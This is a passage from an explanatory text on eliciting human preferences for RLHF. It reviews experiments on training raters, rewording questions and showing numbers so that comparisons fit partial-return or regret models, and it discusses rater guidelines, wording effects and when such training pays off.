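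*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a van on a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal and can collect each coin only once. The table compares two clips of three moves each.

| | Coin clip | Direct clip |
|---|---|---|
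| What the van does | Drives away from the goal and collects two coins | Drives towards the goal |
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Best possible final total | −1 + 41 = 40 | −3 + 47 = 44 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

At β = 1, someone who judges by partial return picks the coin clip 88% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks the direct clip 98% of the time. A system that assumes the wrong rule can infer badly wrong rewards. Suppose the penalty for a move is known but the value of a coin is not. If the system assumes partial return and the person picks the direct clip, it will infer that coins have negative value, because they are the only difference in reward between the two clips.

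People's choices seem to follow regret more closely than partial return. In three of the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants without special guidance picked the clip with lower regret 69% to 73% of the time, and the clip with higher partial return only 54% to 60%. A designer could therefore have the system assume that people choose by regret, but the system would then have to work out the best possible play for each reward function it considers, whereas partial return only requires adding up rewards. Designers may prefer partial return because it is simpler, even if it describes people less well.

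The choice of rule matters less for most chat assistants, because users usually judge a complete answer and the two rules then give the same result. It could matter in longer conversations, where a clarifying question may be of little use in itself but lead to a much better answer later.

### Showing numbers, training people and changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people's comparisons to follow a chosen rule more closely. Their participants, online workers in the United States, first learned the point values of a delivery game by playing it, then compared clips of up to three moves.

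- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, but the researchers did not tell people to use it.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. They then judged 50 pairs on a new map without feedback.
- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

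The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule the researchers were encouraging, compared with the control group's answers.

| Method | People per group | Partial return, control | Partial return, encouraged | Regret, control | Regret, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
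| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The researchers also measured how probable people's answers were under each rule at the best-fitting β. On both measures, showing people the numbers and training them had significant effects for both rules when people stayed with the same game. Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return.

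The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The significance tests treat every answer as independent, although the roughly 500 answers in each training group came from only ten people. Trained participants also saw a question such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group saw a different one, so the results don't separate the effect of training from that of the wording.

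Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome. They removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment. They could recruit replacements, but a robot with one owner can't replace her if she misunderstands the task.

### Effects on the learned reward

To test whether closer conformity produced better reward functions, the researchers fitted one to each group's answers, using the rule they had encouraged that group to follow. They then counted how often a program planning with this function played nearly perfectly, meaning it closed more than 90% of the gap between random and perfect play.

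Showing the numbers generally improved the learned rewards for both rules. Changing the question did too, even though it had not made answers match regret more often. Training people in regret helped, but training them in partial return led to worse results than the control group's, even though their answers matched partial return much more often. The researchers judged these differences from graphs and did not test their statistical significance.

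They attribute the poor result for partial return to a gap in the data. If every clip has three moves, adding 10 points to each move adds 30 points to both clips in a pair. The difference between the clips stays the same, so the comparisons cannot rule out this change. But the change affects what the van learns to do, because a van that earns 9 points for each move, instead of losing 1, does best by driving around forever. Pairs in which one clip ends early can rule this out, but only 72 of the 500 pairs included such a clip.

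The researchers tested this explanation by adding 50 pairs in which one clip reached the goal early. The learned rewards improved for every group when the system assumed partial return. But a program that knew the true reward answered these pairs, so the test doesn't show that people would have answered them equally well. In any case, training people to follow a rule cannot supply necessary information that the clips lack.

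### When training did not carry over

In a follow-up, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different point values. Training on partial return carried over to the space game, but training on regret did not.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. In a survey, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. They also rated their ability to work out the quantity they had been taught lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. Since 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, the calculation may have been more of a problem than tiredness. Regret training also had less room to help, because the control group already matched regret 72.9% of the time. The researchers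 suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

In the space game, the learned rewards improved for both rules, including regret, where conformity had not changed. With only ten people per group, this improvement could be due to chance.

A further experiment tested a different question in a version of the delivery game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, so luck could give a good decision a bad outcome or a poor decision a good one. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to answer by a third rule, *change in expected return*, which measures how much the clip improved the van's prospects, luck included. Answers did not fit this rule significantly better, but they did fit regret significantly better. Designers therefore need to test a new question on people, because it may not have the effect they intended.

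### What works when the reward is unknown

Showing people the true partial return or regret requires knowing the true reward, so it can't help a system that is still learning that reward. A robot could display numbers based on its current estimate. But if that estimate wrongly included no penalty for passing over the laptop, the robot would show a low regret for a path over the keyboard, and an owner who trusted the number would confirm the mistake.

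Designers don't need to know the reward to change the question, or to train people in a practice game with made-up points before asking about the real task. The space game is the closest test of this training, but the researchers taught participants the points for that game too. An owner has no table of points for her coffee, so "the highest score so far" may mean little to her once the practice ends.

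Training also takes time. The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour, and paid $7.50 for the training study and $3.75 for the question study, which suggests that training added about 15 minutes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could make 180 to 300 comparisons in that time.

### Teaching people to say what the algorithm expects

One objection is that these methods teach people to give answers that fit the algorithm's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods leave a person's reward function unchanged and alter only how the person turns it into comparisons. If the owner reports which clip has gone better so far, and the system interprets her answer as exactly that, it can still learn what she wants.

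But people can follow a rule without agreeing with it. After training, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with their rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, although both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. People trained in partial return must sometimes have picked a clip they did not think was better overall. This does no harm if the system assumes partial return, but it would mislead a developer who later reused the answers as overall judgments.

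The researchers also considered whether training had simply taught people the game's points more thoroughly. They argue that a group with a better grasp of the points would have fitted both rules better than the other groups did. In the main experiments, however, each rule best described the people encouraged to follow it. But people trained in regret also fitted partial return slightly better than the control group did, so they may have learned something about the points too. The exclusions also suggest this, since the researchers removed only one of 11 people from the regret group, compared with nine of 19 from each of the others.

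These experiments could not show whether training changes a person's own wishes, because the researchers assigned everyone the same points and did not measure what participants wanted for themselves. An owner who spends 15 minutes learning to value "better decision-making" might start to care more about efficient movement.

Designers could test for this with comparisons on which the two rules agree. If two paths start in the same place, have predictable results and run until the task is finished, the path with the higher partial return also has the lower regret, so learning either rule should not change which one a user prefers. One group of users could judge such pairs before and after training, while another group judged them twice without training. If the trained group changed more of its answers, training probably altered more than how people judge unfinished clips.

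The risk also depends on the instructions. The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" leaves the owner to decide what a good decision is, while the instruction "Prefer the path that stays 30 cm from the laptop" replaces her preference with the designer's. Even a neutral-looking question can exclude something she cares about. If the robot asks about immediate outcomes, she should ignore a spill that might happen an hour later, so the robot would need other questions to learn how much she minds such a spill.

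### Guidelines and wording for chat assistants

Raters who judge chat answers rarely have a table of points, so they have to interpret words such as "helpful" and "harmless", and their instructions can influence their answers in advance. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting preferences is therefore a form of both survey research and content moderation. It measures opinions, but the choice of raters and instructions also helps determine what the assistant may say. From a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example in defining whose opinions the data represent and in checking that questions measure what they should. They do not measure how much a particular instruction changes people's answers.

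Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how raters used their freedom to interpret. They had GPT-4o judge which of two chat answers better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human raters still picked the other answer in 28.9% of cases in the HH-RLHF dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

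Some of these departures may be GPT-4o's mistakes, since two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also disagreed with it in 7% to 16% of cases. The raters had not received these 21 principles, so they were not disobeying instructions. The developers of HH-RLHF had deliberately let them use their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness.

PKU-SafeRLHF also shows how raters' answers depend on the question. For the same pairs of responses, it records which response raters preferred overall, which they judged more helpful and which safer. Buyl and colleagues used cases where principles conflicted to infer how raters ranked the principles for each question. Compared with the overall ranking, the helpfulness ranking reversed the order of 26% of pairs of principles, and the safety ranking reversed 32%.

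These reversals show that an overall preference can't stand in for a judgment of safety. They don't mean that raters were unreliable, because people should answer differently when asked about safety. A personal assistant could ask separately which answer is more accurate and which tone the user prefers. It could then check the accuracy judgments against known facts and accept the tone preferences as given. Buyl and colleagues did not vary the guidelines or compare wordings of the same question, so their results don't show which instructions would make answers more consistent.

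The wording of the material users judge also matters. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's harm ratings for requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, and the researchers themselves decided that the meanings matched. Still, users who contradict themselves like this may need clearer material more than training.

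### Training, switching or trusting less

If an owner's answers fit the reward model badly, the system should first check whether it is assuming the wrong rule for how she compares clips. It can use practice pairs with known rewards on which regret and partial return disagree. Suppose that in each of ten pairs, regret favours one clip by 1 and partial return favours the other by 1. If she picks the clip with lower regret eight times, then at β = 1 the odds are about 400 to 1 that she judges by regret, assuming the two rules were equally likely at the start. The system can then interpret her answers by regret, which takes no further effort from her. Lowering β instead would make the system treat her answers as less reliable while still interpreting them by the wrong rule.

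If she picks each kind of clip five times, neither rule describes her well. The system could reword the question, which takes her almost no extra time, and then repeat the test. It could also let the clips run until the task is finished, so that the two rules agree, but she would have to watch more moves. In the van example, if the van drives straight to the goal after each clip, the final totals are 40 and 44, and both rules favour the direct route, but she has to watch 18 moves instead of six.

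If a user is unreliable with only one type of feedback, it makes sense to switch to another. Someone who finds it hard to imagine how a short clip will continue may have no trouble demonstrating the whole task. Calibrating each type separately would show whether the problem is limited to one type.

Training is worthwhile only if she will give enough feedback afterwards. Suppose she is willing to spend M minutes in total and training takes T of them. If every answer takes the same time and adds a similar amount of information, training pays off when it makes each answer more than

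M / (M − T)

times as informative. With 15 minutes of training, her answers would have to become four times as informative if she has 20 minutes in total, but only 1.14 times as informative if she has two hours. An owner who will answer fifty comparisons at five seconds each has only about four minutes to give, so the training would take longer than all her answers together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not measure how much more informative training makes each answer, so a designer would have to estimate this in a trial.

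Lowering β is appropriate when randomness remains after these remedies, or when the owner has no time for them. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend matching the treatment to the problem. They would exclude or downweight answers that reflect no preference, improve how they ask when people form preferences on the spot, and repair the question or screen raters when the measurement itself fails.

If the question, the feedback type or the owner's training changes, the system has to estimate β again. It should keep interpreting her older answers with the rule and the β that applied when she gave them.
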